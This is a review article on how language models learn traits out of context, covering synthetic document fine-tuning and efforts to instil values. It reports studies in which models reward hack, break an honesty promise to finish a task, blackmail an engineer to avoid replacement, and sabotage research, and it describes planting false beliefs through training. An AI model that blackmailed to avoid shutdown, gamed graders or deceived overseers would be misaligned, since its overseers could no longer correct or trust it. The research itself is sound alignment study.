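# Out-of-context learning of traits and behavioral self-awareness in language models

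## What it means to learn a trait out of context

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can act on information found only in its training text. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Taken out of context* using invented chatbots. They trained a model on sentences about these chatbots, including the statement that one called Pangolin answers in German. When they addressed the model as Pangolin and asked it a question in English, it could reply in German. The prompt did not mention German, and the training text contained no examples of Pangolin's replies.

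Answering in German is a simple habit. Later experiments studied broader tendencies, such as a taste for financial risk or a dislike of one kind of work. In many of them, the training text showed the tendency without naming it, and some of the models could name it afterwards. These results bear on the open practical question of whether a model trained on one researcher's papers and essays would learn that person's general way of judging things or only their subjects and phrasing.

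### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the Assistant

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of books, web pages, code and conversations. To predict what a character in a novel will say or what a forum poster will write, the model has to represent something of that person's aims and temperament. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call each character a model learns to produce this way a persona. Developers then train the model on dialogues between a user and a helpful character, the Assistant, until it plays the Assistant by default. Marks and colleagues think this later training mostly refines a character built from what the model learned in pretraining, though they are unsure how much of a chat model's behavior this idea explains.

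Fine-tuning is training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Experimenters use it because they control exactly which texts are added and can compare the model before and after.

### In context and out of context

When a model answers, its input is the prompt plus whatever it has written so far. This text is its context window. If the prompt contains a few worked examples, the model will usually follow their pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning.

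*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a short primer by one of the researchers behind the Pangolin experiment, illustrates the contrast with a two-step question: who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born? A model can write out that Swift was born in 1989, that Camilo José Cela won the prize that year, and that the answer is therefore Cela, so that every step is in the context window. Or it can answer "Cela" immediately, with no intermediate text. Evans presumes that the model then combined the two facts in its forward pass, the single run of computation that produces the next piece of text. This is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning, but none of that reasoning appears in the context window.

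The model could also have memorized the answer. Evans concedes that experimenters often cannot be sure, and that the best they can do is pick questions whose answers the model is very unlikely to have seen stated directly. The primer also includes an inductive form, in which a model trains on many separate facts or examples and learns the pattern behind them. In this form, some of the inference arguably happens during training, as the model finds a compact way to represent the data. Most of the experiments on traits use this inductive form.

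Berglund and colleagues had defined out-of-context reasoning a little differently. In their definition, a model M reasons out of context when a training document d influences its output M(x) on a prompt x, although seeing how x and d are related takes a sophisticated understanding of both. Influence here means, roughly, that M would have answered differently if its training had included neither d nor another document with the same information. They do not define "sophisticated understanding" rigorously, and they accept that nearly everything a language model does draws on its training to some degree. The Pangolin test rules out two easy ways to get a German reply: telling the model in the prompt to answer in German, and training it on the same question with a German answer that it can repeat from memory. In a harder version, the prompt gave only the name of Pangolin's maker, so it shared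 no keyword with the sentence about German.

Other researchers define the term differently. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues limit it to small logical problems, such as judging whether a < c when the model has seen a < b and b < c only in training. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use it to mean the ability to deduce implications by associating concepts, even concepts with no causal link. They argue that this same mechanism produces both correct generalization from new facts and false statements. If they are right, a model that extends a trait to new situations may also wrongly associate the trait with unrelated concepts.

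"Out-of-context learning" is a slightly wider term that is more useful for traits. It means using something learned in training to respond to a prompt that neither contains it nor spells out the reasoning. The term covers what Evans describes, but it does not imply that a model reasoned its way to making riskier choices.

### Traits and outlooks

A trait, or disposition, is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across situations. It is broader than an opinion about a single question, such as whether a particular drug trial was too small. A tendency to distrust small trials is a trait because it shows up whenever someone presents one, whatever the drug.

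Traits also differ from skills, which are things a model can do rather than things it tends to do. GPT-3, one of the models in the Pangolin experiment, could already write German before it was trained on sentences about Pangolin. Training on those sentences affected when it wrote in German.

A trait is harder to distinguish from a writing style, because both appear in everything a person writes. *Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of models fine-tuned on short stories, provides a useful test, which is whether copying could explain the behavior. If the characters in the stories open every remark with "YEAH", the model may start doing so too, and copying would explain it. But if a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after someone insults them, there is no phrase to copy, because bad advice about planning a trip looks nothing like bad advice about a household repair. A model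 that does the same in new situations has learned something more abstract.

An outlook is a person's connected set of priorities, standards of evidence and habits of judgment, which shapes their answers to questions they have not yet faced. For example, an epidemiologist might want two independent datasets before accepting any effect, and also think that people die when answers come slowly. These are two traits, and the outlook includes how the epidemiologist balances them, such as how much evidence they would want before closing schools in the second week of an outbreak. Someone who had learned this outlook could make a fair guess at what the epidemiologist would do about a contaminated water supply, even if the epidemiologist had never written about water.

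A fine-tuned model can learn a person's writing style without learning their judgment. In *The Model Learned My Voice, Not My Judgment*, a technology consultant describes fine-tuning a model in 2026 on 563 examples drawn from the consultant's own work. The model reproduced the consultant's vocabulary and sentence rhythm well enough to fool a reader, yet it could assess a supplier in a way the consultant never would. One person's trial cannot show that fine-tuning fails in general, but it does show why a convincing imitation of someone's prose is poor evidence that a model has their judgment.

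### From training text to trait

Training text can convey a trait through a description, which states what the trait is without showing it, or through a demonstration, which shows the trait in action without naming it. After training, an experimenter can look for the trait in the model's behavior or in its self-reports.

Pangolin is a case of description to behavior, because the model acted on a statement about the chatbot in its training text. A model can also learn something from a description without showing it in its behavior. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on articles and stories about invented characters. One of them, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from keeping their friends. Training on the documents alone barely changed the models' behavior. But after further training on examples of the duck-like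 explanations, the models began urging users to let their friendships fade, even though those examples never mentioned friendship.

Some experiments train a model on demonstrations of a trait in one domain, then test for the trait in a held-out domain that the demonstrations don't cover. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes one such experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to answer with bird names from the 19th century. The model then behaved in general as though it were living in that century. Marks and colleagues cite its answer that the United States has 38 states. They explain that a person from the 19th century would use such bird names, so the training makes that sort of character more likely, and other 19th-century behavior follows.

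In demonstration to self-report, the model gets the same sort of training and is then asked about itself. Evans gives the example of a model that was trained on risky financial choices, in text that never mentioned risk, and afterwards described itself as "risk-loving". This is usually called behavioral self-awareness, a model's ability to accurately describe a behavior it learned in training, with no examples in the prompt and no training in describing that behavior. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) traces the finding to an experiment that Betley and colleagues published earlier that year. An accurate description need not come from anything like introspection, and researchers disagree about what produces it.

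Experimenters have tested all three of these directly. The question about researchers concerns another case, in which a model learns an outlook from text that shows it without stating it. For example, a scientist might never write "I distrust results from a single laboratory" but, in paper after paper, repeat other people's experiments before building on them and spend a page on what might have gone wrong. A model trained on those papers would have learned some of the scientist's outlook if it raised the same worry, and gave it the same weight, when discussing a study in a field the scientist never worked in.

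A scientist's papers count as demonstrations of the scientist's outlook, but they are much messier than the examples experimenters write. An experimenter who wants to teach a model to take risks can produce thousands of examples that have almost nothing in common except risk-taking. The papers mix the scientist's habits of judgment with a subject, technical vocabulary, journal conventions and co-authors' preferences, and a model could learn any of these instead of the habits. The model would also have more to learn, because an outlook includes how its parts affect one another.

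One experiment in *Story Imprinting* comes fairly close. It used stories in which a character's body language suggests a dislike of working on spreadsheets, although the character never says so and gives good advice about them. Two other models screened the stories, and the experimenters removed any that stated the preference openly. After training on the rest, the Assistant chose spreadsheet tasks less often, so an attitude that a text only implies can carry over into a model's choices. However, this was a single preference, and the experimenters designed every story to convey it.

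### Models of particular researchers

The case matters because several writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, have proposed speeding up the field with models of particular researchers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) discusses the idea that agents trained to imitate people could work as research assistants, along with two difficulties. Human thinking might be hard to reproduce from a record of human actions alone, and a useful imitator would have to maintain its quality in new situations.

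The forum post *Project MIRI as a Service*, named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, proposes collecting everything a researcher has written, fine-tuning the best available model on it, and repeating this whenever a better model comes out. The proposed uses include finding ways around a new set of measures for confining an AI and working out how someone else's solution to alignment could go wrong. The researcher may never have considered either problem, so the fine-tuned model might have no published answer to repeat. One reader suggested comparing the model's answers with the researcher's and asking the researcher to rate how well the model could stand in for them.

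Some such proposals put a person's record in the model's context when it answers, instead of relying on out-of-context learning. *Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a post about the alignment researcher of that name, envisages teams of hundreds of virtual researchers, made by giving a model a person's writings and a clever prompt. *MirrorMind* (2025) describes a more elaborate system that retrieves passages from a scientist's papers and adds a written profile of how that scientist reasons. A fine-tuned replica would not have such a record in its context, so it would have to carry the person's outlook over from training.

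Published work may also contain too little to learn from. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* points out that a ten-page paper can take years of thought but show little of the process. It proposes that researchers save the edit histories of their documents and record their screens and meetings, so that later models can learn how they work as well as what they concluded.

Even a full record would cover only the problems the researcher had already worked on. *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers* considers asking a model for a post that its author, johnswentworth, would write in 2050. The purpose would be to see ideas nobody has had yet, so the model would have to generalize far beyond any existing writing. johnswentworth allows for one exception: researchers who repeat themselves for decades would be easy to predict, but there would be little point in asking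 for their future posts.

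## From a written description to the behavior it describes

The Pangolin experiment was part of a larger test in which Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots and gave each a task. Besides Pangolin, the chatbots included Albatross, which answers incorrectly; Aardvark, which responds to a country's name with its international calling code; and Quokka, which responds to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". Of the other three, one gives the opposite of an adjective, one picks a name out of the input, and one labels the input's sentiment.

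The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions alone and then had it answer 100 questions as each chatbot. The score was the share of answers that fit the chatbot, averaged over the seven chatbots. In the first attempt, the training data repeated a one-sentence description of each chatbot 300 times. The model scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task. One pass through the data gave a better score than five.

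They then had ChatGPT reword each description in 300 ways. "The Pangolin AI replies in German" became, for example, "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". They checked by hand that no rewording contained an example of the behavior. After training on the rewordings, the largest GPT-3 model scored 17%, which is still low but well above the untrained model's 2%.

### Why rewording helped

Berglund and colleagues also added three extra chatbots to the training data, with both descriptions and sample replies, so that the model could learn that a description predicts how a chatbot will respond. The model did no better than an untrained one when given these samples without rewordings, but it did do better when given rewordings without the samples. Rewording even a tenth of the data was enough to raise the score above the untrained level.

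They left the reason to later research. A plausible reason is that a model can predict a sentence it has seen 300 times by memorizing the order of the words, which doesn't help it reply in German when someone asks Pangolin about the weather. Three hundred different sentences have little in common except the link between Pangolin and German, so learning that link helps the model predict all of them.

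A later experiment fits this explanation. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on machine-written texts, such as articles and textbook passages, that present chosen claims as fact. The claims they chose were false, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same account.

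Paraphrases were enough for the model to state a claim when asked about it directly, and more varied text helped little. But varied text made a large difference when the claim mattered only indirectly, as when the model had to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens. The model usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to learn a claim, each about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

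### Reciting a description and acting on it

Berglund and colleagues separately tested whether their models could say what each chatbot does, using prompts that had not appeared in training. With enough data, even the smallest models did this about as well as possible. Acting on the descriptions was much harder, and larger models were better at it.

A model can recite a description using only words like those in its training text. To act as Aardvark, it has to get from a sentence about calling codes to the code for Zimbabwe, with no instruction in the prompt and no chance to write out intermediate steps. It can also fail because it does not know the code. The smaller models did worse at these tasks even when the prompt told them what to do, so some of their low scores reflect missing skills.

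The test was harder still when the prompt named only a chatbot's maker, because the model had to combine two training documents. The best average score over the seven tasks was 9%, but GPT-3 did well on one of them. With one wording of the prompt, it answered most of the Pangolin questions in German, which the researchers could not explain without out-of-context reasoning.

Newer models also show a gap between reciting a fact and using it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each fact. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital to the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time. The researchers then asked each model seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a given group of four cities, and used a fixed rule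 to convert the answers into one of eight cities. The result was the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than for models trained on true statements.

Part of this shortfall comes from the rule, which corrects any single wrong answer. But on individual questions where the true and false capitals had different answers, the smallest model gave the answer that fit the false capital only 42.4% of the time, so there was already a gap before the rule was applied.

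Slocum and colleagues got much better results in practical tasks. Their model used most of the false claims in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, though it did so less reliably with claims that conflict with basic science or history. Tian and Rizoiu may have got worse results with the capitals because they used statements built from templates instead of varied documents, and because they were trying to overwrite facts that appear throughout a model's pretraining data.

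Direct questions can also mislead in the other direction. In a run with fewer false statements, Tian and Rizoiu counted 63 cases in which the smallest model's game choice changed from the true capital to the false one. In 26 of them, the model still preferred the true capital when they tested it directly. Asking a model what a researcher thinks would therefore be a poor test of whether it has picked up the researcher's way of deciding.

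### The reversal curse

While working on the chatbots, some of the same researchers noticed that their models learned facts in only one direction. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) studied this with invented celebrities. One training sentence stated that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. After training on such sentences, GPT-3 gave the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions but the right description for only 0.1% of the names.

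The same thing happened with sentences that put the name first. GPT-3 scored 50% when tested in the order it was trained on and 0% in the reverse order, where it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Paraphrases had helped a lot with the chatbots but made no difference here, because every paraphrase kept the original order.

Another experiment in *The Reversal Curse* is more relevant to traits because it used instructions. The researchers trained some Llama models on sentences of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" and others on "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". Both training sets also included examples of most of the instructions being followed. On the questions without such examples, models trained on the first form gave the right answer more than 80% of the time. Models trained on the second form did so less than 7% of the time, which the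 researchers attribute to chance. So whether a model acts on a description can depend on whether the sentence gives the situation before the response.

The researchers tentatively suggest that training a model to predict the words of "A is B" in order may change its internal representation of A so that it carries information about B. This training doesn't require the model to predict A from B, so its representation of B can stay the same. They cite studies in which editing a fact inside a model changed its answers in only one direction. On this account, a model trained on a description learns to go from a cue to what usually follows it, but not necessarily the reverse.

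A model that has "A is B" in its prompt can easily infer that B is A, so the problem lies in how models learn rather than in their grasp of logic. The way a model trains also matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns to fill gaps using the text on both sides, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues found in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the failure persists even with trillions of tokens of training text. They reduced it by also training on text with the word order reversed, keeping names and similar phrases intact.

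### Inferring a persona from its behavior

In the chatbot experiments, the model had to get from a name to a behavior. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested the opposite direction, where the model had to work out which persona would explain a set of replies. Abduction is inference to the best explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained.

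The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots. They kept Pangolin, used a version of Albatross that gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and added Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. The training text contained no examples of these behaviors. The researchers then gave each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies seemed to match one chatbot's behavior, and asked the model what its name was and how it behaved.

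GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time when shown no replies and at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies, so its success with Pangolin partly reflects an existing preference for the name. It failed to identify Albatross or Axolotl from their replies, and became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing replies full of vowels. GPT-4o mini failed to identify any of the three.

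The models were better at describing the behavior than at naming the chatbot. In one mechanism the researchers propose, the model first infers a description from the replies and then recalls the name that goes with it. The reversal curse would make the second step difficult unless the training text had also put the description before the name. The researchers suggest that Pangolin may have been easier to name because its name breaks into fewer tokens, but they note that this would not explain why GPT-4o also described Pangolin's behavior best.

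In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o on replies with a steadily rising share of words that begin with vowels. The model that had already trained on the descriptions reached a share of 50% after four rounds, while a model without that earlier training took seven. The model trained on the descriptions also called itself Axolotl more often at first, but this peaked in the second round and had dropped below its starting level by the sixth, even though the behavior had become stronger. Imran and colleagues suggest that the model may have been forgetting its earlier training.

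Berglund and colleagues had already found that a description can speed up later training. They rewarded models for writing positive film reviews and gave a reward about ten times larger for replying in German, which the prompt did not mention. A model trained on the chatbot descriptions replied in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps. A model whose training left out Pangolin never found the larger reward. A description that a model hardly acts on may therefore still affect what it learns next.

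### Which sources a model trusts

Real collections of text contain conflicting claims, so a model needs some way to choose between them. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues wrote training data in which two made-up news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave different descriptions of each of 60 invented chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included unattributed descriptions that agreed with one of the two sources. They then asked GPT-3 what the other 20 chatbots do.

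| How often TechNews matched the unsourced descriptions | How often the model gave TechNews's account |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model learned to repeat information from the source with the better record, but it only had to recall a description. Early trials in which it also had to act on the description were inconclusive.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that a source's past reliability can also affect how a model learns from new text. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each definition of an alias began with one of two meaningless tags. In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag always agreed with a set of questions and answers about the alias, and definitions with the other tag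 never did. The second stage contained only new definitions, all of them correct.

Afterwards, the model did better on questions about the new aliases whose definitions carried the reliable tag. It had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but it used the reliably tagged ones more. The researchers found that, after the first stage, a training update that helped the model predict a reliably tagged definition was also more likely to help it answer questions about that alias, which may explain the difference. The effect was small, and the data were artificial. In one test, definitions with a completely new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why.

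Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in more natural text and found almost none. They rewrote their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all, and the model accepted the false claims to the same degree each time. Replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the wording may not have been the cause. Belief depended much more on whether the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another.

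These findings are compatible. In the 2023 experiments, the training data showed which source was right, and in Berglund's test the sources also contradicted each other, so the model had reason to prefer one. Slocum and colleagues varied how prestigious the sources looked, but all the documents supported the same claim. Their result suggests that a prestigious source adds little when nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicts the claim. It does not show that models would ignore a source's record of accuracy when documents disagree.

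### Describing a view in order to reject it

Researchers often write at length about views they think are wrong. An essay might spend four pages making the best case for a theory and one page explaining why it fails. A model trained on that essay could learn the theory without learning that the author rejects it.

Some evidence supports this worry. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. Both notices reduced belief in the most absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. The models easily recognized that the documents were false when shown them in a prompt and asked whether they were trustworthy, but training on the same text still led them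 to believe the more plausible claims.

The researchers did succeed when they began each training conversation with an instruction that listed the false claims, identified them as false, and told the model to pretend otherwise. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer answered as though the claims were true. They think the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. A similar instruction at the top of documents, which are closer in form to an essay, worked less completely.

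The wording of a denial may matter too. After reading *Negation Neglect*, a paper named for models' failure to learn from statements that something is false, LessWrong user gabeorosan ran informal tests of different denials. Stating that a document was false had little effect, but attributing it to a known fiction writer, or having a credible expert deny the claim, significantly reduced belief. gabeorosan guesses that these forms are closer to what models see in pretraining. If that is right, a critique that names who holds a view and argues against it should work better than a bare disclaimer. Published criticism usually has that form, and it also spreads its objections through the text, whereas the notices in Slocum's experiment came before documents that otherwise asserted the claim throughout.

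Authors can also replace the wrong account with the correct one. Tian and Rizoiu tried this with Facebook posts that wrongly reported more than 180 arrests for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires. Models trained on corrected versions did so in 3 of 36, close to the 1 of 36 for models trained on unrelated text.

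A correction that comes later may be less effective. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capitals and then on true ones. The models went back to answering correctly when asked directly, but the choices that depended on those answers did not recover. Similarly, a model trained on a researcher's early papers and then on a retraction might give the researcher's current view when asked, but still make some judgments based on the old one.

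## Training on documents that explain a character and its values

Most of the descriptions discussed so far concern a single habit or fact, such as a chatbot that answers in German. AI developers also want models to learn a whole character, with values that guide it in situations nobody anticipated. Several developers have tried to teach a character by training models on many machine-written documents that describe it and explain why it acts as it does. They usually train on example conversations too, so their experiments show what descriptions add to demonstrations.

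### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

The method is synthetic document fine-tuning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) start by writing several paragraphs about a world in which a chosen fact is true, such as one where OpenAI's leadership insists on double quotes instead of single quotes in computer code. A language model then breaks this account into separate facts and expands them into thousands of documents in many formats, including blog posts, internal memos, news articles and academic papers. One document is the transcript of an imaginary staff meeting, where a speaker explains that the boss sees double quotes as a reflection of the company's core values.

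In the last step, the researchers train the target model to predict the documents piece by piece, as in pretraining. For a document made of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, training adjusts the model's weights to reduce

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Nothing in this formula refers to beliefs or behavior. The model only gets better at predicting text from a world where the fact is true, and the researchers then test whether it acts as though it lived in that world. Each world took about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens.

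The documents need to vary for the same reason that the chatbot descriptions needed rewording. To get this variety, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, have Anthropic's model Claude list about a hundred types of document and split each into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its skepticism about AI progress. Claude drafts several documents for each subtype, and a fresh copy of Claude rewrites every draft. A final scoring step removes documents that fit the intended character badly.

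Training on documents takes more work than stating the fact in the model's prompt, but Slocum and colleagues found that models tend to keep a false claim they learned from documents when an opponent argues against it, while they often give up one from their prompt. Many experimenters mix ordinary pretraining text into the documents, partly so that the model does not bring up the new fact in unrelated conversations. Developers call this training midtraining when it comes after pretraining but before the main training on conversations.

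### Imitating a behavior and acting on a fact

Out-of-context learning can lead a model to cheat on tests in at least two ways. A model trained on a document that describes AI models cheating may imitate them because it has learned that AI models cheat. If the document states only that cheating earns higher marks, a model that starts cheating is using that information to get higher marks rather than imitating.

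Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote one set of documents in which Claude often reward hacks and another in which it never does. Both sets discussed the behavior without giving examples of it. Training on the first set raised the largest model's rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and training on the second lowered it to 3.5%. Imitation could account for much of this effect. When the researchers put a smaller model through more realistic training afterwards, the worst effects largely disappeared and the milder ones became much weaker.

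To rule out imitation, Højmark and colleagues checked that their documents described what various parties reward or prefer and left out how AI models respond. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores the model's attempts and high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. In the test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

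A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. After training on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and leadership prefers finishing the task, it did so 9% of the time. The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so nearly all the change came from the second set. For an earlier version of o3, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both versions had learned the same facts, but the later one depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted, so the effect of a described fact can depend on the dispositions a model already has.

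Training a model on documents about other people can also change how it treats those people. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) wrote matched sets of documents about the same uses of AI assistants, changing only the users' motives. In one set, researchers request literature reviews to make findings accessible to their peers and to practitioners, while in another they do so to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. The model trained on the hostile set inferred bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models.

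The researchers also had the models play a game in which a player starts with $10 and sends some of it to a partner. The amount triples on the way, and the partner may return part of it. When the partner had kept nearly everything in ten previous exchanges, the model trained on hostile users sent almost nothing, while the model trained on generous users sent about $4.30. Kumar and colleagues then rewrote the documents to suppress descriptions of how AI assistants behave. The models' beliefs about users still shifted, so the models had learned something about people and were not only copying a suspicious assistant in the documents.

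A model trained on documents about a character's values might refuse to deceive someone because the documents describe an AI that refuses, or because it learned a reason from them that also applies to the case at hand. The difference matters most in situations the documents do not describe, where the model has no example to imitate.

### Stories and articles about well-behaved AI

Ordinary pretraining text contains many descriptions of AI, including fiction and research about systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that learns to predict what an AI assistant would do may therefore predict misbehavior. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models' training data differed only in the text about AI.

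The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it would serve the AI's own ends against its developers' intentions. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents in which AI systems behave well, about 1% of the training text, cut this rate to 9%. Removing most of the existing text about AI cut it only to 31%, and adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%.

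A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45% is weak evidence that ordinary text had taught the model to misbehave. The fall to 9% is stronger evidence that the documents on well-behaved AI changed its behavior. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, so the model probably learned more than the answers to particular questions. For each of the other questions, they had generated an average of about 2,800 documents with similar scenarios.

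All the models then went through the same training on conversations and preferred answers, including some safety examples. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. This later training reduced the gap between them from 36 percentage points to 25. Developers may not need to train a model from scratch to get this benefit, since a model trained on the documents only in the last 1% of its base training did almost as well after the same later training.

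OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the documents on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained it on 230,000 of them, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, documents about well-behaved AI still helped and documents about badly behaved AI still hurt, but the differences were smaller. In tests where the model used tools to carry out a task as an agent, neither set made a significant difference on average.

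In ordinary conversation, both sets of documents tended to improve the model's behavior compared with no documents. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may have made the topic more salient to the model, regardless of how the AI in the text behaved. If so, the model had not taken on the character in the documents. However, the documents described many different AIs in unconnected scenarios and did not explain the values of a single character.

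### Explaining Claude's constitution to Claude

Anthropic has written a constitution for Claude, a document describing how Claude should think, behave and weigh its goals against each other. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about this constitution and then tested them in situations the constitution does not mention. In the best-known test, the model works as a company's email agent and learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that the engineer is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail.

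Training on a large collection of documents about the constitution, combined with fictional stories about admirable AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many showed an AI handling an ordinary difficult conversation. They also described the character's reasons and inner state, which conversation transcripts usually leave out. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced bad behavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers do not know whether including the character's reasons was responsible, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked. Because the characters were AIs, the model may also have connected them with the Assistant more easily than it would human characters.

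In separate experiments, the researchers trained on example conversations. They had Claude write tens of thousands of situations similar to their tests, and compiled about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Training on these only reduced misalignment from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved properly in both sets, but discussed its ethical reasons more often in the new one. The best version reduced misalignment to about 3%.

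This comparison is good evidence that a demonstration can contain the right action and still teach little. It does not fully isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the extra instruction also encouraged openness and deference to human decisions. But a further experiment supports the same explanation. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant has nothing to gain from misbehaving. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of transcripts that closely resembled the tests. In the full method, Claude rewrote each answer before training to match the constitution more closely, and misalignment was about 1%. Misalignment was 19% when the researchers skipped that step.

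Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the format of the text matters. They turned each document into a conversation in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the document's content. Models trained on the original documents did better on questions about the constitution's contents and made up fewer details. The gap between the two formats was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers think that models get used to learning facts from documents during pretraining, while conversations mostly teach them how to use what they know. Training on a conversation in which the assistant produces unfamiliar information may even teach the model that the assistant invents things.

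### What Claude thinks and what "you" think

After training on the documents, the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The difference remained when later training included good examples of the assistant answering in line with the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues found it even in the finished Claude Opus 4.5, and they take it as a sign that the model has not fully adopted the Claude persona. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research, and it behaved much worse when the scenario called the AI by a name other than Claude.

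*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) treats this attachment as a separate step, called persona binding. First, a language model adds short first-person reflections by a character with chosen values to ordinary pretraining documents. The model being trained learns to predict both, and so learns to simulate the character. Later training then has to make the Assistant that character, but could create a new one instead. On this view, a model trained on text about a researcher could become good at reporting what the researcher thinks without changing how it makes its own judgments.

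A model can also know about a character before it behaves like it. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents in which Gemini has certain good traits. The early models became better at naming these traits when asked about important values, but did not reliably show them in conversation. Adding conversations that demonstrated the traits changed behavior more reliably. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents. Their models that remembered the constitution better also tended to give better answers about values and to blackmail less.

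### The cheese experiment

A model can learn the wrong rule from demonstrations even when each one is sensible. Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and trained it on examples of this. The model began asking for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?". The examples all fitted the intended rule, but also the simpler rule of always asking.

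In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used documents to resolve this kind of ambiguity. Their method is named after the model spec, a document like Claude's constitution in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. In their simplest experiment, the demonstrations were conversations in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value things that are cheap and easy to get, because they like things associated with America, or simply because they like those cheeses.

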